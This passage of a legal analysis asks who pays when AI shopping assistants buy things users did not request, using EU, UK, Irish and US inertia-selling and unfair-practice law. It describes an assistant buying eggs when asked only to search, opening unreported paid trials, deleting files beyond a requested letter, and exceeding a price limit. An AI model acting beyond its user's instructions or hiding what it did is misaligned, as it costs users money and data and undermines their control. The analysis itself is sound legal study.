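Point 29 of Annex I to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids a trader to demand payment for products it supplied that the consumer did not solicit, or to demand their return or safekeeping. "Products" includes services. Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority has to show only an unsolicited supply and a demand, not that the demand misled anyone or changed anyone's decision. A trader who sends a gift and asks for nothing does not break the rule.

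The ban allowed authorities to punish traders, but it did not give consumers a defence against a demand for payment. The EU legislature added that defence in Article 27 of the Consumer Rights Directive, *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). Article 27 frees the consumer from "the obligation to provide any consideration", meaning payment or anything else given in return, and provides that not responding to the supply does not count as consent. It covers goods, services, digital content and utilities such as water and gas, but only where point 29 prohibits the supply. To use the defence, a consumer must therefore establish both parts of the ban.

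Article 27 does not settle who owns the goods. English law treats them as a gift, and Dutch law lets the recipient keep them without paying. German law bars the supplier's claims but does not specify an owner, so the supplier might still own goods it can never recover. Someone might litigate the question over an expensive item such as a laptop, though not over eggs.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the directive that contains point 29. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal re-enacts the substance of that directive as a regulation, while a companion directive amends the Consumer Rights Directive. Because Article 27 refers to point 29 by number, consumers need the new law to preserve both the ban and Article 27's reference to it. If it does, the ban will apply directly across the EU, but the exemption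 from payment will still depend on national laws.

### The British, Irish and American versions

Paragraph 31 of Schedule 20 to the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans supplying products "that have not been requested by the consumer" and then demanding payment, return or safe storage. Section 236 frees the consumer from paying and lets them treat unrequested goods as an unconditional gift. Both provisions have been in force since 6 April 2025.

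Under section 125, *Inertia selling*, in the Irish Statute Book, consumers need not pay for something supplied without any request "by or on behalf of the consumer". This wording could decide a case about an AI assistant, because an assistant's order is, on most readings, a request on the consumer's behalf. A consumer could argue that software that buys when told to search is not acting on anyone's behalf, but the wording favours the merchant. The EU and UK texts mention only the consumer, which leaves more room to argue that the request must be the consumer's own.

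The American federal rule is section 3009 of title 39 of the US Code, *Mailing of unordered merchandise* (1970). It is stricter than the European rules in one way, because the sender breaks the law by mailing the goods, even if no bill follows. The recipient may keep, use or throw away the goods. The sender must enclose a notice explaining this and may not mail a bill or a reminder. The ban exempts only clearly marked free samples and goods from charities seeking donations, and recipients may keep those too. According to the FTC's page on the *Postal Reorganization Act*, section 3009 authorises the agency to prosecute such mailings as an unfair or deceptive practice.

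| | What triggers the rule | What the consumer gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unsolicited product and a demand for payment, return or safekeeping | No duty to pay | Who owns the goods |
| UK | Unrequested product and a similar demand | No duty to pay; goods become a gift | Gift rule for services |
| Ireland | Supply without a request by or on behalf of the consumer | No duty to pay; goods and services become a gift | Supplies requested on the consumer's behalf |
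| US (federal) | Mailing goods without the recipient's "prior expressed request or consent" | Goods become a gift; no bills | Services, software and anything not sent by mail |

The last limit excludes the subscription in case B and the added assistant in case C. It also appears to exclude the eggs, because a delivery worker brought them to the door. Shoes sent by post would be covered, and the word "expressed" would help a buyer who had expressly asked only for a different pair. The merchant would answer that the order was itself an express request, and that American law generally attributes such orders to the person using the software.

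### SIM cards with services already switched on

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "solicited" in *Wind Tre and Vodafone Italia* (2018). Two phone companies had sold SIM cards in Italy with internet browsing and voicemail already activated. They charged customers for using these services unless the customers asked to have them switched off, and had not properly told them that the services were active or what they cost. Apps that stay connected could also take a phone online and run up charges without its owner's knowledge. After customers complained, the Italian competition authority fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000 in 2012.

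A consumer solicits a service only by making a free choice, which requires clear and adequate information from the trader, including the price. The Court therefore considered it irrelevant that customers often had to do something, such as dial the voicemail number, before they owed any money. Dialling a number without knowing what the call costs is not a free choice to buy the service. The option to have the services switched off did not change this, since customers who did not know about the services were unlikely to use it before the first bill. The Court left it to the Italian court to verify the facts and decide what an average buyer of a SIM card would have known.

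In this case law, the phones that connected by themselves most resemble an AI assistant. Although the owners had bought the phones and inserted the cards, the Court did not consider that they had chosen the resulting connections. But the companies that charged for the connections had also activated the service and failed to explain it. The judgment therefore helps consumers less against a merchant that explained its prices properly and received an order from someone else's software.

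### Water for a new occupant

In *Stichting Waternet* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021), a consumer moved into a home in Amsterdam in September 2012 without telling the water company. The previous occupant kept paying the bills until January 2014. The company sent the consumer a welcome letter in November 2014, followed by invoices. The consumer used the water but did not pay for any supplied between January 2014 and November 2016, so the company sued for €283.79. Two Dutch courts refused to order payment because they considered the supply to be inertia selling.

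The Court of Justice disagreed, subject to the Dutch courts confirming the facts. The occupant knew that the home had a water connection and that water costs money. There was also only one possible supplier, whose rates only covered its costs and depended on how much water the household used. The court therefore gave weight to the occupant's conscious act in this case. Someone who turns on a tap knows roughly what they are getting and that a bill will follow, whereas the Italian customers did not know they were using a paid service.

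The Court also held that Article 27 and point 29 do not govern how contracts are formed. National law does, and the EU rules determine what happens if there was inertia selling. A consumer can therefore argue that the eggs were unsolicited even if national contract law attributes the order to the consumer. But it would be strange for a court to uphold the order and then excuse the buyer from paying, unless the merchant had done something wrong.

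### The eggs and the shoes

If case A had happened in Europe, Fowler could have relied on the wording of *Wind Tre*, under which a supply is solicited only if the consumer made a free choice. Fowler did not choose to buy eggs. The grocer would reply that the Court was asking whether the trader had given enough information to make a choice possible, and Instacart's checkout displayed the price to whoever was placing the order. The Court also derived its test from the definition of aggressive practices, and delivering groceries to a customer who appears to have ordered them hardly seems aggressive.

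The grocer would probably win that argument. Point 29 makes no exception for innocent traders, so if the eggs were unsolicited, a shop that filled a normal order and charged for it would have committed a practice that is unfair in all circumstances, even though no sensible authority would fine the shop. A court can avoid that result by deciding whether there was a request based on what reached the merchant.

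Payment is another obstacle. The typical victim of inertia selling has the goods and an unpaid invoice, and needs only a reason not to pay. Operator had already paid with the saved card. A consumer in that position has to recover the money, which is usually harder than withholding it. Rüfner notes that in most legal systems, a recipient who pays for unsolicited goods accepts the seller's offer. A merchant could argue that the assistant's payment was such an acceptance, but this argument works only if the payment counts as the consumer's act.

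Even if the consumer won on all these points, the eggs might not be free. Most countries' laws under the 1997 directive made an exception for suppliers who delivered by mistake, for example because they wrongly believed that the recipient had ordered the goods. These suppliers could reclaim the goods or seek compensation. The text of the UK's section 236 has no such exception, which seems to make British law more generous to consumers. The lack of an exception may also make British judges more reluctant to find that nobody requested the eggs.

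The merchant's position in case E looks even stronger, because the merchant sent the pair that the assistant ordered and the consumer did want shoes. If the assistant had ordered the right pair and the merchant had sent the wrong one, the dispute would mostly be about performance of the sale. Point 29 contains an exception for substitute products, but the merchant did not substitute anything, and the exception refers to the 1997 directive, which the EU repealed in 2014.

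A shop that pays an assistant a commission to promote its shoes has a weaker claim to innocence, because it helped bring about the order. This is a little closer to sending goods that nobody ordered. But many shops pay for referrals, and paying for one does not mean the shop knew that this customer had set a limit of €60. The right of withdrawal is a better remedy because the shop gets its shoes back. The rules on unsolicited goods could let the consumer keep the shoes for free, and a court would hesitate to impose that on a shop that sent what the order specified.

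### The free trial

Case B depends on whose act opened the trial. If the law treats the assistant's click as the user's, the user requested the trial but may not have requested the paid subscription that followed. Under *Wind Tre*, the user requested the subscription only if the converter company gave clear information about it and its price. If the company prominently displayed "€20 a month after 14 days", it can argue that it informed whoever was signing up. If it hid the price, the monthly charge looks much like the voicemail charge in *Wind Tre*.

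If the click was not the user's act, nobody on the consumer's side requested the subscription. The user's failure to cancel would not count as consent either, because under Article 27 silence after an unsolicited supply is not consent. The company could still argue, as the grocer did, that it had no reason to doubt the sign-up. Unlike the grocer, though, it lost almost nothing by providing a month of a file converter that went unused. A court might therefore be more willing to release the user from paying the €20 than from paying for the eggs.

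The result would be clearer if the assistant's provider also owned the converter. Its software would then have opened a trial of its own product, for which it would later send a bill. The provider would have both placed and filled the order, which is close to ordinary inertia selling.

### The assistant added at renewal

Case C most resembles the SIM cards, because the provider adds a service the user did not request, switches it on and charges for it. If the user first learns about the assistant and the extra €3 from the bill, the user has a strong argument under *Wind Tre* for not paying the €3. The other €10 remains due, because the user ordered the original subscription.

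The provider would reply that it sells a single product whose contents and price have both changed. Software companies often add features, and few people would call a better spell-checker an unsolicited supply. This reply is fairly strong if the assistant is inseparable from the rest of the product, but much weaker if the provider still sells the old version at €10 to customers who ask for it, because the assistant then has a visible price of its own. The Australian case against Microsoft concerns a similar arrangement.

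Advance notice could change the answer. An email before renewal that names the assistant, states the new price and explains how to decline gives the user the information that the Court required. A user who reads it and renews has made a choice. It is less clear whether a user who never opens the email has made one. The sentence about silence in Article 27 covers silence after a supply, so the provider could argue that ignoring an earlier notice is different. That argument seems weak, since a free choice ought to involve more than leaving a message unread. *Waternet* doesn't help the provider much either, because the provider's customers can choose another software company and no public authority supervises the provider's prices.

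### A bill for work nobody requested

Case D gives these rules a payment to cancel only if the provider charges by usage. Suppose it bills two cents for each step the assistant takes, and the user asks only for a draft letter to the landlord:

| What the assistant does | Steps | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the letter | 15 | €0.30 |
| Sends the letter | 5 | €0.10 |
| Opens, sorts and deletes the files in a folder | 300 | €6.00 |
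| Total | 320 | €6.40 |

The user requested work worth €0.30. The other €6.10 is for tasks that the user did not ask for and the letter did not require. The provider supplied this extra work and is demanding payment for it, so both parts of point 29 appear to be met. Unlike in case A, there is no outside merchant to protect.

The provider could compare itself to the Amsterdam water company, since the user knew that the assistant was metered, knew the rate and started it deliberately. But the Amsterdam occupant decided when to turn the tap on and off, whereas this user started the assistant for a letter and the software kept running. The phones that went online by themselves are a closer comparison, although the Italian customers did not know the price and this user does. A court would have to decide whether knowing the rate is enough when the user cannot predict the quantity. It probably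 should not be enough for a separate task, such as clearing out a folder.

The argument would not work if the assistant had taken 300 steps to write the letter. The user would then have received the requested service, done wastefully, and the complaint would be about its quality. It will often be hard to tell these cases apart from a bill that shows only a total, so a user would need an itemised record of what the assistant did. A successful claim would cancel only the €6.10 and not bring back the photographs.

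### Extending the rule to the provider

There is a good case for applying the rule to the provider when the assistant buys from a third party. Inertia selling is unfair because one party starts a transaction and leaves another, who did nothing, to undo it. In case A, the provider's software started the transaction, and the consumer has the same trouble as someone sent a book they didn't order. The provider can also prevent the next mistake much more easily than the consumer or the grocer can.

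British law offers some support for this. Under the CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, anyone who promotes or supplies another trader's products to consumers is a trader. CMS considers the definition of a commercial practice wide enough to cover how providers design and operate their assistants. A lawyer could argue that a provider whose software picks the eggs, orders them and has them delivered is "supplying" them under paragraph 31. The demand for payment is harder to establish, because Operator used the card without demanding money from Fowler. That is arguably worse, but a court may not want to read "demand" that broadly.

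The main objection is that an innocent merchant would lose both the goods and the price because of the provider's error. Section 236 frees the consumer from "any obligation to pay" for the products, and does not limit this to obligations owed to the trader who broke the rule. If the provider counts as the supplier of the eggs, the consumer may therefore owe the grocer nothing. The gift rule is narrower, because it applies only "as between the consumer and the trader". The grocer could perhaps demand the eggs back, but this would be little help if the consumer had already used them. The merchant could not inspect the assistant's design, and CMS points out, in discussing the rules on pre-sale information, that the merchant has no influence over how the assistant works.

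This objection is convincing against the rule as it stands. Even when the rule applied only to suppliers who had themselves sent unordered goods, German lawyers criticised it harshly, partly because it amounted to taking the supplier's property. There is far less reason to take the property of a merchant who filled an order in good faith.

A legislator could avoid the problem by leaving the sale in place and making the provider refund the consumer. In case A, the grocer would keep its $31.43 and OpenAI would repay Fowler. The legislator would also have to decide what happens to the goods, since a consumer who gets a refund and keeps them has an incentive to claim that an ordinary purchase was unrequested. The law could require consumers to return shoes to get the refund, but with eggs the provider would probably have to accept the occasional false claim or check its own record of what the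 user asked for.

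## Unfair commercial practices

The law on unfair commercial practices regulates how businesses behave, so an authority can use it against the company whose software made the mistake without affecting the grocer's sale. The EU, the UK and the United States all have general tests of unfairness, broad enough to cover conduct legislators didn't foresee. But the European and British tests developed around sellers who lead people into bad decisions, and an assistant that buys eggs without being asked hasn't led the consumer to make a decision.

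### The European tests

Under Article 5 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a commercial practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader, judged by honest market practice and good faith in the trader's field. It must also materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is a legal benchmark for someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful, so an authority does not have to show that the practice affected an actual consumer.

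In case A, OpenAI might struggle to show that it was diligent. The industry is too young to have many settled customs, but OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying, which suggests that it thought a careful provider would. Distortion is harder to show because Fowler never decided to buy eggs, so a lawyer would have to point to an earlier decision. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about an Italian shop's advertised laptop offer, the Court of Justice held that transactional decisions include those directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter the shop. Deciding to pay for a subscription to an assistant qualifies, and deciding to log the assistant in to a grocery account is perhaps comparable to deciding to enter the shop.

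The directive also describes two kinds of unfair practice in more detail, misleading and aggressive. A practice is misleading if it gives false information or otherwise deceives people about things like the product's main characteristics or price, or if it leaves out or hides something the average consumer needs to know. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Apart from inertia selling, which is blacklisted as aggressive, unrequested purchases don't fit the aggressive category well, because a person who isn't asked is under no pressure.

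An authority that proves a misleading action does not also have to prove a lack of diligence. The Court of Justice decided this in *CHS Tour Services* (2013), where an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised the agency exclusivity but broke the promise, so the advertisement was false even though the agency had been careful. A provider that advertises that its assistant always asks before buying would be in much the same position if the assistant bought something without asking, even if the provider had designed it carefully.

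Since 2022, member states have had to let consumers harmed by an unfair practice claim compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the end of the contract. These remedies apply against the trader that behaved unfairly, so in case A they would be useful only if that trader was OpenAI.

### The British version

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the same categories: misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence. Each is unfair if it is likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise. UK consumers therefore face the same problem of identifying a transactional decision. Their individual right to undo a contract or claim a discount is also narrower than the public ban, since it covers misleading and aggressive practices but not a breach of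 professional diligence alone.

The Act matters more for its penalties. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, so a provider with a turnover of £5 billion would risk a fine of up to £500 million. An individual with a $31.43 complaint could not threaten a comparable penalty, but the CMA is unlikely to open a case until it has seen many such complaints.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

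Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids both unfair and deceptive practices, with a separate test for each. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

This test does not require a transactional decision, so it suits an unrequested purchase better than the European tests do, although American contract law helped Fowler less than European law would have. Courts have repeatedly treated billing people without permission as an injury in itself, and a small harm to many people can be substantial.

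The test for deception is simpler than the test for unfairness. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to weigh benefits, on the theory that false statements seldom have any. Fowler can't sue under either test, because only the FTC can enforce section 5. Individuals have to use their own states' consumer statutes.

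### What the practice is when software errs

Each of these laws applies to a practice, and a lawyer could describe the egg purchase as one in several ways. The narrowest is to treat the single purchase as the practice, which European law allows. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a subscriber the wrong end date for a period already paid for. The subscriber relied on that date when cancelling and received a further bill. The Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single consumer can be a misleading practice, even though the company had acted unintentionally and the subscriber could have found out the right date.

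But the subscriber in that case read the wrong date and acted on it, whereas Operator's purchase gave Fowler no information to act on. Operator did display a wrong total, but Fowler was away from the computer and made no decision because of it. The single purchase is also hard to challenge as unfair in the United States, where one overpriced carton of eggs is not a substantial injury.

A lawyer could instead challenge the provider's decision to release an assistant that can make payments without a confirmation step, or with one that sometimes fails. People made that decision, and it affects every user. Both the American unfairness test and the European standard of professional diligence are well suited to assessing it.

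Finally, the commercial practice could be what the provider tells people about the assistant. This would meet the European requirement of a transactional decision, because a customer who subscribes on the strength of a false assurance has made one. Whether the assurance is false depends on its wording. One unrequested purchase is enough to falsify "It will never buy anything without asking you", but "We have trained it to ask before it buys" may remain true even after many failures. A court would have to decide whether ordinary customers take the second sentence to mean the first. If they do, a provider that knows how often the assistant fails and doesn't mention it also risks liability for a misleading omission.

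None of these descriptions requires the provider to have intended harm. Under the European directive, authorities can stop an unfair practice without proving intention or negligence, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent either. This is sensible for software, since an assistant can do things that nobody at the provider intended, as when OpenAI's assistant bought eggs for Fowler. Care still matters under the test of professional diligence, where a provider would have a decent defence if it had tested its assistant properly and nobody could have predicted the failure.

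When an assistant first places an unrequested order, its engineers are dealing with a bug. If the company measures how often this happens and carries on, it has decided that its users will bear the cost. If the assistant places ten million orders a month and one in a thousand is unrequested, users would pay $314,300 a month for 10,000 unwanted orders at the price of Fowler's eggs. Carrying on isn't automatically unlawful, because every product fails sometimes. Whether it is unlawful depends on how large the harm is and how cheaply the company could have prevented it, which the FTC and several technology companies argued about for most of a decade.

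### Apple and Google: charges by children

The closest precedents concern children playing games on their parents' phones and tablets. The games were often free to download but sold virtual food, coins and costumes for real money, and the app store charged the parent's account. As can happen with an assistant, the parent had given the child access to a means of payment, and the child bought things the parent had not approved.

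| Company | How charges went through | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | One password entry allowed 15 minutes of purchases | Settlement, January 2014: full refunds, at least $32.5 million |
| Google | No password at first, later a 30-minute window | Settlement, September 2014: full refunds, at least $19 million |
| Amazon | No password at first, later for some purchases only | Court ruling on liability, April 2016; order for a year-long refund process instead of a lump sum, November 2016 |
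| Epic Games | Saved card and a single button press | Settlement, December 2022: $245 million for refunds |

The FTC's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014) contains the complaint, the order and the commissioners' opinions in the first case. Apple asked for the account password when a child tried to buy something, but the prompt contained no information about the charge and looked the same as the one for installing a free app. Entering the password approved the purchase and started a 15-minute window in which the child could buy more without it. Single purchases cost up to $99.99, and Apple kept 30% of the revenue. One parent reported that their daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called "Tap Pet Hotel".

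The majority of commissioners objected to Apple's failure to tell parents about the 15-minute window, not to the window itself. A few words on the existing prompt would have been enough. Tens of thousands of people had complained, and the press had reported the problem in late 2010 and early 2011. The commissioners said they did not expect a company to foresee everything that might go wrong with a complicated product. Maureen Ohlhausen, who voted with the majority, stressed that Apple had known about this problem and left it in later versions.

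Joshua Wright's dissent contains most of the arguments a provider of AI assistants would want to make today. Apple's customers had downloaded 50 billion apps, so even 200,000 complaints would be four per million downloads. Wright assumed, generously, that unauthorised purchases were ten times the settlement, or $325 million, and calculated that this was about 4.6% of App Store sales over five years. Most customers liked not having to type a password each time. Wright also knew of no earlier case in which the FTC had used its unfairness power against a company alleged only to have charged people inadvertently.

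The majority replied that a company with a huge customer base may not injure large numbers of people just because they are a small percentage of the total. That seems right, since a test based on percentages would let the largest companies do the most harm before anyone could stop them. Wright's point about design is stronger. A feature that annoys a few people and helps millions isn't obviously unfair, and regulators are not especially good at designing software. But the FTC had asked for a sentence on a screen, which would barely have inconvenienced the satisfied customers.

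The definition of consent in the order against Apple would suit AI assistants fairly well. Apple must obtain "express, informed consent", an affirmative act made close to a clear disclosure of the charge, its amount and the account to be billed. Apple may also get consent to future charges in advance, if it explains the scope and duration of the permission and how to revoke it. In either case the procedure must be reasonably likely to ensure that the person who consents is the account holder. A general permission such as the one behind Google's "Buy for Me" could meet these conditions, but a click by the assistant could not. The order binds only Apple, which admitted no violation, but it indicates what the FTC regarded as adequate.

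Google's conduct was similar. The FTC (2014) alleged that Google at first required no password for in-app purchases, and that when it added one, it did not mention that entering it once allowed further purchases for 30 minutes. Google's employees called the resulting refund requests "friendly fraud" and "family fraud", and the company's practice was to send parents to the app's developer first. A consumer whose assistant has bought something from an outside merchant could easily be passed between the assistant's provider and the merchant in the same way.

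### Amazon: the ruling

Apple and Google settled, so no court examined the FTC's theory until Amazon contested its case. Amazon's first defence was that the purchases were authorised because a child using a parent's device had actual or apparent authority to buy on the parent's behalf. A grocer would make nearly the same argument about an AI assistant logged in to a customer's account.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2014), Judge John Coughenour of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case and was sceptical of Amazon's argument that children had apparent authority to make purchases. He noted that courts rarely find that someone had apparent authority to act for a consumer in FTC Act cases. The one example in the precedent Amazon relied on involved both a payment mechanism that the customer had handed over and the special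 customs of aviation. He left the point open because Amazon's terms of use were not yet properly before the court, but was "not inclined" to extend apparent authority to children without better legal support. He also doubted that authorisation would necessarily defeat an unfairness claim. A purchase might therefore bind Fowler to Instacart under contract law even if the conduct that led to it was unfair under section 5.

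The court ruled for the FTC in April 2016, without a trial on liability. In the passages the FTC quotes, the judge addressed all three elements. The injury was substantial despite Amazon's many refunds, because many customers probably never noticed the charges, and others were also harmed by the time they spent getting their money back. Carrier Management (2016) reports that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them. Customers could not reasonably have avoided the charges, because most did not know that purchases inside a "free" app were possible. On the benefits, the judge accepted that people like a smooth experience but found that Amazon could have provided one while still asking for consent.

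Amazon had improved its design in stages. Until June 2013, according to Mondaq, the only warning during the download was near the bottom of a long description, in the same type as everything else. Davis+Gilbert (2017) report that Amazon introduced a password prompt in March 2012 for charges of $20 or more, and in May 2013 for first purchases on its Kindle Fire tablets. Even after June 2014, owners of first-generation devices could make purchases of $1 or less without a password. These partial safeguards did not shield Amazon from liability for the charges they missed. An assistant that asks only about purchases over $50 would have the same gap, and would not have asked before buying the eggs.

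The FTC wanted Amazon to pay a lump sum of $26.5 million for unauthorised in-app charges. Fortune (2016) puts those charges at an estimated $86 million, but Carrier Management gives that figure as the total of in-app sales, of which an estimated 42% were unauthorised and $10 million had already been refunded. Carrier Management's account is more plausible, since 42% of $86 million is about $36 million, which leaves about $26 million after the refunds. In November 2016 the judge refused the lump sum and instead ordered Amazon to run a refund process for a year. According to Hunton, the judge had also refused a permanent injunction because there was no real danger that Amazon would repeat the conduct. The parties' appeals ended in April 2017.

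### Epic Games: the missing confirmation step

The case against Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, involved adults' mistakes as well as children's purchases. The FTC alleged that players could buy an item by pressing one button, and that some did so while trying to preview it or wake the game from sleep mode. On a PlayStation, the same button previewed some items and bought others. Epic also saved the account's payment card by default, and until 2018 a child could use it to buy the game's currency without the cardholder doing anything.

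More than a million people complained. Epic's own staff had proposed a confirmation screen, and one of them called its absence "a bit of a dark UX [user experience] pattern". According to the FTC, Epic rejected the idea partly because it would reduce "impulse purchases". A fraud consultant had also recommended checking the card's security code, which Epic did only after billing for millions of transactions. Some customers who disputed charges with their card company lost access to everything they had bought.

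Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds and, separately, a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The order forbids it to charge anyone without affirmative consent. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a ruling on a missing confirmation step, but it is a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. Epic also looks considerably worse than a typical provider of assistants, because it left out the step partly to profit from unwanted purchases, whereas OpenAI included a confirmation step that failed.

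### The eggs and the trial under these precedents

In case A, Fowler paid Instacart and OpenAI took no share, whereas Apple, Google, Amazon and Epic all billed the customer themselves. The difference probably doesn't protect OpenAI, because a company can cause an injury under section 5 without collecting the money. In *FTC v Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a website liable for creating and delivering cheques without verifying who had ordered them, even though fraudsters had used the site to draw on other people's accounts. Operator's role was more direct, since it placed the order itself.

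The substantiality of the injury depends on how many people were affected. One unrequested egg order would not be enough, but a few thousand similar orders probably would be, particularly if OpenAI had records of the failures and had changed nothing. The balance of benefits would also be more contested than it was for Amazon. A password prompt takes a parent a few seconds, whereas a person who uses an assistant to avoid thinking about shopping loses part of that benefit each time it asks for confirmation. This defence is better suited to cases where the user has given the assistant permission to buy. Fowler had asked only for a search, and it is hard to see how anyone benefits from an assistant that makes a purchase when asked only to search.

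A deception claim would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers. Operator's design included a confirmation step, so the FTC would look for statements that led reasonable users to rely on that step, and for warnings that it might fail. A prominent warning would help OpenAI against the deception claim, but might hurt it under the unfairness test by showing that the company knew of the risk.

Case B involves two businesses. If the file converter's page hid the monthly price, the claim against the converter is ordinary. Wright, dissenting in the Apple case, mentions an earlier FTC action against a pornography website that did not disclose when its "free tour" ended and a monthly membership began. A 2010 federal statute also requires online sellers to get express informed consent before charging for a trial that renews automatically.

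If the page was clear, the consumer would have to argue that the converter, like Amazon, charged an account holder who had not consented. That argument is weaker against the converter. Amazon sold games meant for children and received complaints that children were making the purchases, whereas a small software company may not know that its new customer is an assistant. The argument might be stronger if the company's records showed hundreds of sign-ups by assistants, each followed by one converted file and months of unused subscription.

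The claim against the provider is stronger in case B than in case A, at least if the assistant never reported that it had opened a trial. The provider's silence makes the €20 charges unavoidable, because a user can easily cancel a trial they know about. The charges also bring no offsetting benefit, since free software would have converted the file. Under European law, the silence could be a misleading omission. The directive's definition of a transactional decision includes deciding not to act, and a user who lets the trial run has arguably made such a decision. The provider would answer that a person who knows nothing about a subscription has not decided to keep it. A court would probably resist that argument, because accepting it would favour the traders who hide the most.

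These rules are easier to apply to cases C and E because the company itself made the choice the consumer objects to. In case E, an undisclosed commission is material information, because a user who knew of it might have checked the basket before letting the assistant pay €75 for shoes when the limit was €60. In case C, the €13 renewal would be misleading if the provider presented it as the only option while still selling the old version at €10. If the provider explained both options properly, the increase would probably not be unfair.

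### Whether users could have changed their settings

Companies in these cases regularly replied that customers could have protected themselves. American law does not treat harm as unfair if consumers could reasonably have avoided it. Amazon offered parental controls called Kindle FreeTime from 2012, and Truth on the Market's *FTC v Amazon* (2016) criticises the court for disregarding them. Wright thought most of Apple's customers needed only "common sense and a modicum of diligence" to protect themselves, because they had typed a password and Apple emailed them receipts.

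The reply is persuasive when people know about the risk and the setting works. A parent who has had one surprise bill and does nothing is in a weaker position than a parent who has had none. The same will be true of users of AI assistants. In February 2025 few people had experience of software that could spend their money, but in a few years a user who gives an assistant unlimited access to a credit card will find it harder to claim to be surprised.

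In case A, however, Operator was already supposed to ask before buying. The purchase went through because that safeguard failed, so Fowler could not have prevented it by finding a setting to turn the safeguard on. Deleting the saved cards from the grocery accounts first would have worked and taken a few minutes, but it is a strange precaution to demand of someone whose assistant was designed to ask for permission. Staying at the computer to watch would also have worked, but it would have defeated most of the purpose of using an assistant.

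In case B, the user could have withheld card access or given the assistant a card with a low limit. Whether it is reasonable to expect this depends on what the provider said about trials and subscriptions, since users do not take such precautions when they ask for a file conversion. Refunds do not fully settle whether the harm was avoidable either. The *Order Granting Amazon's Motion to Stay Monetary Relief* records that the court rejected Amazon's argument that its refund policy made the harm avoidable, and that it kept to that view while the appeal was pending.

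A setting protects the user more reliably when it works outside the assistant. If the payment system requires a fingerprint, no purchase goes through without one, even if the assistant has misunderstood the user. An instruction to ask first works only if the model follows it. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher, writing in The Regulatory Review, propose that every shopping agent should have an "off button". They have in mind purchasing decisions with personal or political meaning, such as gifts and boycotts, but a button that cut off the assistant's access to payment would also make the providers' reply much more persuasive. Users who then chose automatic purchases after a clear explanation of the limits would have little to complain about as long as the assistant stayed within them.

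### The CMA's guidance and research of March 2026

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published two documents about AI agents on 9 March 2026. Under its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to train their agents to respect consumers' rights and obtain any consent the law requires, monitor how they perform, and correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. The CMA doesn't promise leniency for a first error, but its advice on monitoring and correction would make it difficult for a provider to defend an error it knows its agent keeps making.

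The guidance is mainly about agents that a business uses with its customers, for example to answer questions, handle refunds or run advertising, rather than assistants that shop for the consumer. One example is close to a shopping assistant: a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results must be accurate and match the customer's criteria, and the business must disclose its links with suppliers. The provider in case E would fall well short of both requirements. But the agent in the example only recommends deals, and the guidance doesn't discuss agents that also make the purchase.

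The research paper published the same day, *Agentic AI and consumers*, closes with a case study of a personal shopping and finance agent that switches suppliers, cancels subscriptions and makes purchases within limits the user has set. The CMA lists safeguards such as mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, good audit logs, and clear accountability, "including liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". That phrase describes cases A and E almost exactly. However, the CMA calls the list illustrative. It does not specify who would be liable, to whom or under which section of the Act, so a consumer could quote the list to a provider but could not sue on it.

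An assistant that works for the consumer can still be compared to an employee of its provider. This doesn't conflict with contract law's tendency to treat the assistant as the user's tool, because that rule settles whether the user owes the merchant money, while the comparison with an employee concerns what the provider owes its own customer. If a customer asked a concierge company for egg prices and its employee bought the eggs, the grocer could keep the payment and the customer would complain to the concierge company. On this view OpenAI would have to answer for Operator's conduct towards Fowler, but the CMA would still have to fit that conduct into one of the Act's categories, and the requirement of a decision by the consumer makes this awkward.

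The CMA advises having a "human in the loop" who checks that the agent is making correct decisions. This part of its advice would need adapting for purchases. A retailer's staff can review a sample of refund decisions and correct the bad ones afterwards, but an assistant provider's staff can't review millions of grocery orders, and they wouldn't know which ones the customers wanted. The user does know, so the user has to be the human in the loop, and the assistant has to ask before it pays.

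## Dark patterns, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Asking for permission before a payment protects the user only if the assistant's request is presented fairly. A provider that wants fewer interruptions can use a dark pattern, designing the screen so that nearly everybody presses "always allow" and grants a permission they may regret. The assistant's own behaviour can also resemble a dark pattern, as when it changes a task without telling the user, and a dark pattern on a merchant's page can lead the assistant to accept an extra charge. Consumer law deals best with the provider's screens, because there a company misleads a person. It is less well suited to the other two cases, where software is either misleading the user or being misled itself.

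### Screens that ask for permission

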